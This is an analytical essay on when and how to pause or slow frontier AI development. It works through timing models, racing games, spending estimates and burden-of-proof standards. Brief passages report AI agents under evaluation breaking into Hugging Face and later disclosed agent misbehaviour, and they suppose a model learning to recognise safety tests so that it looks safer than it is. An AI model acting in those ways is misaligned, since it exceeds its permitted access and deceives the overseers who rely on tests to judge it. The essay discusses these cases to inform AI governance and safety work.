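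A complete pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues if people keep running existing models. How much a pause helps therefore depends mainly on safety productivity, which is how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard of later systems.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's simplest model allowed only launching now or never. In a later model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he lets people choose the date, and keeps the same life expectancies of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at *p* and falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. The launch date that gives people the longest average life is

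*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)],

where *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, *m*<sub>0</sub> is today's death rate (2.5% a year) and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the death rate after a successful launch (0.07%). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is now. The formula gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
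|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is fast, researchers soon finish most of the work. When it is very slow, waiting adds little safety while people go on dying of other causes. The best wait is longest when progress is intermediate to slow, because the gains are worth having but take years to add up. But if catastrophe is nearly certain and research barely helps, the best choice is never to launch.

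Slow safety progress is a reason to launch early only for someone who already finds today's risk acceptable. It favors launching early under Bostrom's values because they already make a 50% risk worth taking. Under the decision table's values, launching at a 50% risk is worth −150, so if research can't lower that risk, the best choice is never to build.

#### When to stop waiting

Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk of launching AGI against the background risk of extinction from other causes. In this model, people should wait as long as another year's delay would raise the chance of a safe launch by a larger percentage than the background risk for that year.

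In Binder's example, research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year. If the launch risk is 20%, another year of research cuts it to 18% and raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%. That is a relative gain of 2.5%, far more than the background risk, so waiting is worthwhile. Once the launch risk has fallen to about 1%, another year raises the chance of success only from 99% to 99.1%. This gain is about the same as the background risk, so it is time to launch.

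Bostrom's formula has the same structure, but its background danger is ordinary death, which makes a large difference because it is about 25 times as likely each year. The middle row below uses the decision table's values and an assumed loss of 2 points for each year of delay.

| What a year of waiting costs | Launch when the risk has fallen to | Wait if the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year |
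|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deaths | 19% | 9 years |
| 2 points, when success is worth 100 and losing control −400 | 4% | 24 years |
| A 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes | 1% | 38 years |

Three people who agree about the research could therefore disagree by decades about when to launch. They should check whether they agree on what would be lost by waiting before they argue about how fast safety is improving.

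#### Pausing late

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after developers have a finished system and before they release it, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the research. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In this version of the model, it can be worth hurrying to finish the system, and the best pause before release often lasts between a few months and a few years.

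He also adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. Such tests can tell a 95% risk from a 10% risk but can barely tell 10% from 20%. With tests available, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working if it keeps failing, rather than to launch on a fixed date.

The weakness in this advice is that these models assume AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch. Developers might lose control of a system while still studying it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were under evaluation at the time. Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous once such systems exist, and finds that doubling the death rate shortens the best pause only modestly. But a superintelligence that could escape might add far more danger than that. A late pause makes sense only if the developers can safely contain what they have built.

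### How pauses go wrong

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also lists ways a pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Badly designed rules may add paperwork without improving safety. Work may move to less careful developers, or into military programmes if those are exempt. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI progress is explosive when it ends.

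A short pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may find another delay more comfortable than launching.

Bostrom's list of dangers includes no probabilities, so it can't show that pauses usually fail. He also mentions benefits, such as more money for safety research. Several of the dangers have obvious remedies. A pause with a stated research goal and a date for reviewing the results is less likely to drift, and limits on accumulating chips would reduce the jump in AI capabilities after the pause. Stopping the work from moving elsewhere is harder.

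### Gan's two promises

Gan asks whether a regulator who doesn't know the safety productivity can promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a limit on delay. In his main scenario, no stage of AI development may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival catch up.

The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, by which Gan means an irreversible loss of control. He then works out how long safety research would need.

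1. With no safety research at all, running the final system would carry a state hazard of 2.82 a month. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. At this rate, catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average.)
2. The ceiling is about 0.049 a month, so the final system's hazard is 57 times too high.
3. Dividing a number by 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
4. If the laboratory devoted all its compute (its chips and the power to run them) to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the assumed productivity. Before rounding, that makes 17.2 months in total.
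5. The laboratory has 30 months: the 18 it would take at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay.

At the assumed productivity, the research would take 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 available. At half that productivity it would take 34 months, which is too long. The break-even point is 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the assumed value, and below that no plan can keep both promises. The actual threshold is higher, because 0.57 assumes the laboratory devotes all its compute to safety for 30 months, which would leave none for building the final system.

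#### Learn, then replay

Gan describes a plan that comes close to this limit. The laboratory stops advancing its AI for the first 12 months and puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows the development schedule it would have followed at full speed, one year late. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so by then the laboratory has four times as much. Development that would have taken half its compute a year earlier now takes one eighth, leaving seven eighths for safety research.

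| Safety productivity, compared with the assumed value | Can the regulator keep both promises? | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of services to customers over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, with 12 months of learning | 8% | 13% |
| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of learning | 8% | 4.1% |

The 13% loss over five years understates what customers would notice, because they would get nothing for 30 months. The loss looks small because compute and AI quality grow so fast that most of the value comes at the end of the five years.

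The ceiling also limits risk less than it seems to. A hazard of 0.049 means a 4.8% chance of catastrophe each month, and 30 months at the ceiling would make catastrophe about 77% likely. The risk is 8% because the plan keeps the hazard well below the ceiling most of the time.

#### Where the numbers come from

Gan's inputs are judgements. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, as does the estimate that a system of outside safety assessments would cut the risk to 40%. Gan converts that estimate into a safety productivity by treating the system as a 12-month pause. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard. If a different forecaster had expected the assessments to cut the risk only to 60%, the assumed productivity would be far lower.

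If the journey took 36 months at full speed, the two thresholds would fall from 0.57 and 0.69 to 0.50 and 0.59, but the plan would lose 43% of five-year services. The most important assumption is that safety knowledge gained from weaker models still protects people from stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless along the way, learning first would keep both promises only if productivity were higher than Gan assumes. Irving found that Sparrow's good behaviour didn't carry over to poetry, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

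This also helps settle whether to pause early, as in Gan's plan, or late, as Bostrom suggests. Gan compares 12-month pauses that start at different times. In his main scenario, pausing at once is best and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Pausing much later is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge also fades. If productivity triples and half of the early knowledge fades, the best time to start is after about nine months, which gives a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing at once. Pausing too early does little harm in these examples, but pausing too late can do much more, because three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months.

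### When a pause only adds danger

Gan also calculates the value of pausing for one more month, assuming the laboratory then carries on exactly as it would have without the extra month. This value is the share of future hazard that a month of research removes, multiplied by the total hazard still ahead, minus the hazard of pausing for that month.

At the start of his scenario, the remaining hazards add up to 1.39. A month of research at the usual effort removes about 8% of that, or 0.12, while pausing for that month adds only 0.002, so the pause does far more good than harm. By month 16, the models are so dangerous, and so little development remains for research to make safer, that another month of pause would add more hazard than it removes.

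If research during a pause is completely unproductive, the pause only adds risk. Suppose the current models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and a government pauses development for a year but leaves them running. People then face about an 11% chance of catastrophe during the pause, followed by all the dangers they would have faced anyway. The remedy is to make the research productive or to stop running the dangerous models as well.

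Slowing down has the same problem. One rule Gan examines cuts the share of compute used to develop stronger AI from 50% to 7.7%, which extends the 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory stays longer at every dangerous level.

There is an exception when compute keeps growing during a pause. The laboratory then has more compute when work resumes and can pass through the most dangerous levels faster. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the very start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, while one that starts after about month 13 raises it. Relying on this benefit would be unwise because it disappears if rapid advances are more dangerous than gradual ones, as Bostrom fears they will be when a pause ends.

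### Speed limits that change with the evidence

A fixed pause can be too long or too short, because people choose its length before they have learned anything. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses a more flexible rule. The paper assumes that people learn about a technology both by developing it or using it more widely and by waiting. Further development or wider use may create an irreversible danger, while waiting delays the benefits.

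One proposed rule is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far a technology may advance in each period, and tightens or loosens the cap as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might let developers double their training compute every six months, lengthen the interval to a year if control methods start to fail on new models, and shorten it again if the methods improve.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best adaptive speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company has privately learned and however much more willing than society it is to take risks. A company that goes slower than the limit may have seen something worrying or want to keep its options open, and society gains from that caution too. The regulator therefore needs a firm limit but no tax on companies that stay below it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, of all the rules with this guarantee,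 only the adaptive speed limit leaves the regulator no reason to abandon it later. Otherwise, a company might gamble on the regulator giving way.

The proof doesn't show where the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to enforce it. They also assume a single company and a regulator that can see how far the technology has advanced. If a laboratory can hide its strongest model, or a competitor is outside the regulator's reach, the guarantee no longer holds.

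Their main model covers only learning about a danger, but they show that the result still holds if people can also reduce the danger over time. In that version, harms are harder to fix once a technology has reached a large scale, which is another reason to do the safety work early.

They also discuss the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, which gave the need to learn more as a main reason. They think the letter now seems premature, because more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal by building them. They wrote this in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed most of its agents' misbehaviour. But their point about learning from building still holds, because researchers in 2023 had no such agents to study.

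### How much to spend

Spending money is another way to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and asks how much it is worth spending to make it less dangerous. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. On that basis, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US GDP per head (about $85,000).

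How much of that to spend depends on what the spending achieves, which nobody knows. In Jones's main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction about ten years away. Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The figures in the table are for each year until the danger arrives and count only people alive today.

| Case | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
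|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Spending can eliminate at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain figures at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was low and spending was ineffective.

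Each of Jones's simulations finds the best spending for someone who knows how effective it is, so the 8.1% average isn't the best choice for someone who doesn't know. His test for whether to spend anything is more useful here. Spending is worthwhile if the first dollar brings more than a dollar of benefit. In the main case it brings about $3. If spending were five times less effective, it would bring 60 cents, and the best amount would be zero. Someone who thinks these two cases are equally likely expects $1.80 from the first dollar, so they should start spending, measure the results and adjust.

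Money can't fully replace time, though. In Gan's scenario, increasing the share of compute for safety research twentyfold makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. That is another assumption, but a plausible one, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. It makes sense to increase spending before imposing a long delay, because a government can more easily cut an ineffective budget than recover lost years.

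### Signs that a delay is buying safety

The lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence of safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, show how a developer can grow slightly more optimistic with each month without a disaster and carry on, even though a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. This is most likely when the harms are rare and extreme. They favour a hard limit that changes only when the regulator's own beliefs change, whatever good news the developer reports.

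It is better to look for evidence of safety productivity itself.

| What to check | The delay is probably buying safety | It probably isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on new tests that developers haven't trained for | They fall steadily | They fall only on familiar tests |
| Methods developed on one model | They work on the next, stronger model | Researchers have to start again each time |
| Compute that the pause frees | It goes to safety research | It goes to customers, or to AI development under another name |
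| Chips and algorithms | Limits cover them too | They pile up, ready for a sudden jump |
| The end of the pause | Results decide it | Officials keep postponing it without new evidence |

In Gan's scenario, a paused laboratory that moves its freed compute to safety research learns more than four times as fast as one that uses all its compute to serve customers. Regulators could fairly easily check whether a laboratory is training new models, but Gan acknowledges that they would find it harder to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable.

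The regulator can also use a falling failure rate to estimate roughly how long the pause needs to last. Suppose a model fails 40 of 1,000 new tests in January and 20 of 1,000 equally difficult ones in April. The rate has halved in three months. If the target is 1 in 10,000, the rate must halve between seven and eight more times, which would take nearly two years at the same pace. If only six months of the pause remain, the regulator should extend it, increase the research or give up the target. If the model still fails 38 tests in April, a longer pause wouldn't solve the problem and would mostly add danger.

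Such a forecast is only as reliable as the tests. A model that has learned to recognise them would produce the same falling numbers, so the regulator should also have outsiders hide flaws in models and see whether the laboratory's researchers find them. If the researchers still miss most of these flaws after an extra year, the delay has achieved very little.

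## Allowing for rivals who may build anyway

So far, the decision table has included only one builder of advanced AI. In practice, if one laboratory or country holds back, a less careful one may go ahead, and the result would affect everyone.

### The table with a rival

Suppose a laboratory has a rival that would build with today's methods and do no further research. If the laboratory never builds, the rival has a 50% chance of building anyway. If the laboratory does research first, the rival has a 25% chance of building before the research is finished. The rival's success counts as 100, the same as the laboratory's own, and its failure as −400. These figures, like the others in the table, are invented.

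Never building in state A, for example, now gives an even chance of 0 or 100, which averages 50. The last two columns use chances of 40%, 30% and 30% for the three states.

| | A: control works now | B: only after more research | C: never works | Expected value without a rival | Expected value with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build now** | 100 | −400 | −400 | −200 | −200 |
| **Research first** | 92.5 | −32.5 | −137 | 48 | −14 |
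| **Never build** | 50 | −200 | −200 | 0 | −100 |

The rival makes both cautious options worth much less but doesn't raise the value of rushing. If the rival builds, the result is the same as if the laboratory had built now, which is worth −200. The value of the cautious options can therefore fall towards −200 but never below it, so rushing would be no better than holding back even if the rival were certain to build.

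Rushing helps only a builder who is more likely than the rival to keep control. Suppose the laboratory's own methods had a 60% chance of working today, and the rival's still had a 40% chance. Building now would then be worth −100. It would beat doing research first only if the rival had more than about a 60% chance of building during the delay. Every laboratory in a race can believe it is the careful one, so an outsider should ask for evidence of this.

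Many people would object to counting a rival's success as equal to their own, especially if the rival is an authoritarian government. If the rival's success were as bad as losing control, research first would fall to −64 and never building to −200. Even then, building now would be the best choice only if the rival had more than about a 55% chance of building during the delay. The argument for racing therefore holds only if the rival is close behind and its success would be very bad.

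The table also assumes that if research reveals the danger, the rival believes the result and doesn't build. If the rival ignored the result and had a 50% chance of building overall, researching first would score about −40, which is still better than never building.

An agreement that reliably restrained the rival would raise the score for research first from −14 back to 48, a gain of about 62 points in this example. An imperfect agreement would also help, because each percentage point off the rival's chance of building during the delay adds about 2.5 points. An agreement that left a 5% chance of cheating would still raise the score to 36.

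### The unilateralist's curse

Rivals can be dangerous even if all of them are careful and want what is best for humanity. Suppose five developers each test an uncontrollable system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is

1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 41%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a person deciding alone acts wrongly 16% of the time. With five people, somebody acts wrongly 58% of the time. Nobody in the model is biased towards acting, but the person with the most optimistic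 estimate decides for everyone. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought that a few "could do little harm".

The curse weakens the case for doing research first. With one builder and a 10% false-pass rate, it was better than never building as long as the chance of state C was below 65%. If five laboratories each do the research and any of them may build after a pass, the chance that at least one gets a false pass is 41%, and the limit falls to about 35%.

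One remedy is for each developer to assume it is the most optimistic in the group and ask whether its estimate would still justify going ahead. In an example where good and bad actions are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. Another remedy is to let the group decide. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until they met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines.

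#### What correlated errors change

Developers' errors aren't fully independent, because developers hire from the same places, read the same papers and use similar tests. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance that somebody wrongly went ahead would be 10%, the same as for a single developer. The last column below shows a case in between, with a 5% chance that a shared flaw misleads all five and enough individual error to bring each developer's total chance of error to 10%.

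| Who must judge the system safe before anyone builds | Chance of building an uncontrollable system, independent errors | With a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 41% | 28% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Correlation makes the curse milder but voting much less useful, just as repeating a test that an AI recognises adds little evidence.

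Using AI models as the judges may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Regulators would gain more from one evaluator who uses different methods than from several who repeat the developer's tests.

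Group decisions have drawbacks too. If each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe system, and any of them can veto it, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures, and that the vote could include everyone affected. The second answer fits superintelligence well, because almost everyone it would affect has no part in building it.

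### Why builders race

The unilateralist's curse can arise when everyone wants the same thing, but in racing models each team also wants to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, teams think losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

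If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises that chance by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both mean less safety. A larger *µ* means more, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

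The formulas for all three levels of information give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With enmity (*e*) at 1 and a rival 0.2 behind in capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. But public information can lower the risk when enmity and the importance of skill (*µ*) are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 78% if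 each team knows only its own capability and 67% if everything is public.

This model is not a good reason for laboratories to hide their progress, because the teams in it choose their safety level once and can't respond to one another or make a deal. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can damage the trust that agreements need.

#### What newer models add

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that can watch each other and react. Each firm can stop for good, but the danger ends only when both have stopped. If the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to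 get.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, racing has a limit, because a firm that stops knows its rival will follow. A delay in learning that the other has stopped can remove that limit. But a shorter delay doesn't always help if each firm suspects that its rival would never stop. The paper's formulas and example profits give the following results when racing leads to disaster after a year on average and each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop.

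- If news of a stop takes three years to arrive, willing firms can stop together on an agreed date, because waiting for confirmation is too dangerous. They may also race for ever.
- If it takes one year, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and both race for ever.
- If it takes three months, racing for ever is no longer stable, because a firm gains by stopping first and letting a willing rival follow.

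A slightly better inspection system could therefore do harm where trust is low, while a much better one would help.

Pauses can also be temporary. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that safety research advances at a steady rate and that danger arises only when the most advanced AI gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, firms always race. If it is high, the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies is pacing, in which the leader pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety research. In between, either racing or pacing can be stable. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their strongest models until release, because a firm that cheats can build up a large lead before its rival reacts. Hiding capabilities reduced the danger in the older model, but it is harmful in this one because firms can use information about each other's capabilities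 to hold each other back.

However, profit-seeking firms might start to pace themselves far too late. If profits would grow by 30% a year when both firms race and by 10% when both keep pace with safety, and the risk of disaster is constant over time, the formulas imply that the firms do better by pacing together only when racing carries more than about an 18% chance of disaster each year. These firms lose only their future profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the harm to society would find pacing easier.

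*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. In the model, each firm spends a larger share on speed when there are more firms. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that drops out will still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win.

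Giving every firm more computing power raises the risk when there are many firms but can lower it when there are few, because they spend some of it on safety. Restricting computing power could therefore raise the risk in a small industry. A firm that credibly commits to going slowly can lead others to slow down, and so can a cautious public project. Rivals can also slow a firm down without any such commitment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that some firms delay so that they can learn from others' experiments.

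*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that three racing laboratories have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same AI Futures Project estimate that Gan uses. The chance falls to 5.8% if they all follow a common rule. If the risk from racing is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but a common rule removes most of the risk in both cases. Racing also makes laboratories undervalue delay. In the 75% case, a racing laboratory accepts a month's delay only if the delay cuts the hazard by at least 8.3%, which is 33 times the reduction required under the common rule.

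### What happens if everyone believes the same thing

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that this is true only if the players think the risk is low. In its model, the first AI built settles the outcome, and if both sides build, they are equally likely to win. As before, the table below scores winning at 100 and losing control at −400. It also scores a win by the other side at −100.

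| Chance of losing control | Neither builds | You build alone | Both build | The other side builds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 50 | −40 | −130 |
| 60% | 0 | −200 | −240 | −280 |
| 100% | 0 | −400 | −400 | −400 |

At a 10% risk, each side does better by building, whatever the other does. At 60%, each side prefers not to build if it is sure the other won't, but prefers to build if the other does. The preference changes at a risk of 100/(100 + 400) = 20%, which is also the break-even risk for a single builder. Above 20%, neither side has a reason to cheat on a treaty as long as each is confident that the other will comply.

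If everyone were certain that control was impossible, no one could gain by building, so restraint would serve each side even without a treaty. In the model, the AI of the side that loses the race is harmless. If that AI could also escape control and cause a disaster, joining the race would add danger, and restraint could be best for each side even at risks below 100%.

When the risk is uncertain, governments can disagree about it, and the most optimistic one can lead the others to build. If one government puts the risk at 10% and another puts it at 60%, the first builds whatever the second does. The second would have preferred that nobody built, but it now expects −240 from joining and −280 from staying out, so it joins too. Persuading the most optimistic builder is therefore more useful than raising the average estimate. An experiment whose result this builder has agreed in advance to accept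 would help more than another survey of people who are already worried.

Beliefs about the rival matter as much as beliefs about the risk. Bostrom and colleagues describe Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

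### Is a slowdown in one country enough?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagreed about this at the end of 2026, though both want AI to advance more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites AI's benefits, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that people can build it safely. Anthropic has still delayed training its next model.

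He also relies on what he calls a Race to the Top, in which a company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them. He says that recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice have told the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then became more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence to stay ahead, which encourages others to do the same, and that its safety standards are still badly inadequate.

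The AI Futures Project responded a day after Amodei's essay appeared. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States isn't nearly that far ahead of China, so it probably needs an international agreement. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help.

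The project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and it would then go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

Amodei and Lifland disagree less than it sounds. Amodei's earlier plan included coordination with China on safety alongside export controls, and Lifland acknowledges that Amodei never explicitly says a domestic slowdown would be enough. They differ most on how quickly research can reduce the risk. The table uses invented figures for the lead (one year) and the starting risk (50%).

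| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk after using up a one-year lead | Time needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 18 years |
| 50% | 25% | 5.6 years |
| 90% | 5% | 1.7 years |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects it to fall by 90% a year could expect it to reach 1% within the lead. Amodei's position depends on something close to that, but his essay offers no evidence for such a rate. Gan's scenario supports him more, since a 12-month pause in it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, but few people would call 15% very small. The AI Futures Project has the better argument on this point.

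Its own plan deals less well with the possibility that China doesn't respond. A pause uses up part of the United States' lead, and the country might need that time later, when its models are more dangerous. A pause that can end at any time is also a less convincing signal than a permanent stop, though the possibility that American work will resume gives China a reason to reach a deal. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. That makes a limited pause less risky, and it can begin while the two governments negotiate.

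## Setting conditions for going ahead and for stopping

A government that chooses to do research first has to decide in advance what evidence it would need to let developers build, what evidence would lead it to stop them, and what happens if the evidence never becomes clear.

### Who has to prove what

A burden of proof determines which side wins when the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden, so the defendant goes free if the jury can't tell who is right. Some guilty people escape as a result, which courts accept because convicting an innocent person seems worse. Requiring AI developers to show that people can control a system might hold back one that people could have controlled, while requiring critics to show that people can't control it might let developers build one that nobody can control.

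How much evidence to demand depends on how bad each mistake would be. With the decision table's values, going ahead breaks even at a 20% risk of losing control, so a developer would have to justify 80% confidence that control will work. If losing control were valued at −9,900 instead of −400, the developer would have to justify 99% confidence, and the requirement would reach 100% only if the loss were infinitely bad.

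It also matters whether a halt would ever end. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little. She thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about a technology this useful. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause could mean superintelligence is never developed, and that this would be worse than a moderate existential risk. On this view, AI is advancing so fast because investment keeps growing, and investors who were scared off might not come back.

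Suppose a halt costs 10 points if work resumes and 100 if it never does, and that halting reliably prevents a loss of control.

| Chance that a halt becomes permanent | Building now is better only if the risk of losing control is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 100% | 20% |

Someone who shares Grace's confidence should therefore demand much stronger evidence from developers than someone who shares wolajacy's fear. Grace has the better argument about whether a delay would be permanent. wolajacy accepts that computer chips would keep improving without the investment boom, and cheaper chips would make it easier to start again, so a long delay seems more likely than a permanent one.

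### Three standards

Yampolskiy proposes the strictest standard, that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can do so safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports developing it. The most permissive standard lets developers build until somebody shows that their systems are dangerous.

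| Standard | What happens if nobody ever settles the question |
|---|---|
| Proof of control | Nobody builds |
| Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody builds, unless scientists and the public come to agree without proof |
| Build until somebody shows danger | Developers keep building |

Yampolskiy's standard would block a superintelligence with only a 1% risk of escaping control, even though building it would be worth 95 points in the table. SciTechDaily's *Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2024) quotes him as saying that no controllable design exists. If he is right, his demand for proof amounts to a permanent ban on superintelligence, and he could defend it more clearly as one.

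In the same article, Yampolskiy also makes the milder suggestion of classifying every AI as controllable or uncontrollable and considering limited moratoriums and partial bans. He adds that people may never make AI 100% safe but can make it safer in proportion to their efforts. A partial ban on the uncontrollable class would be easier to apply than a demand for proof, but someone would still have to decide how much risk puts a system in that class.

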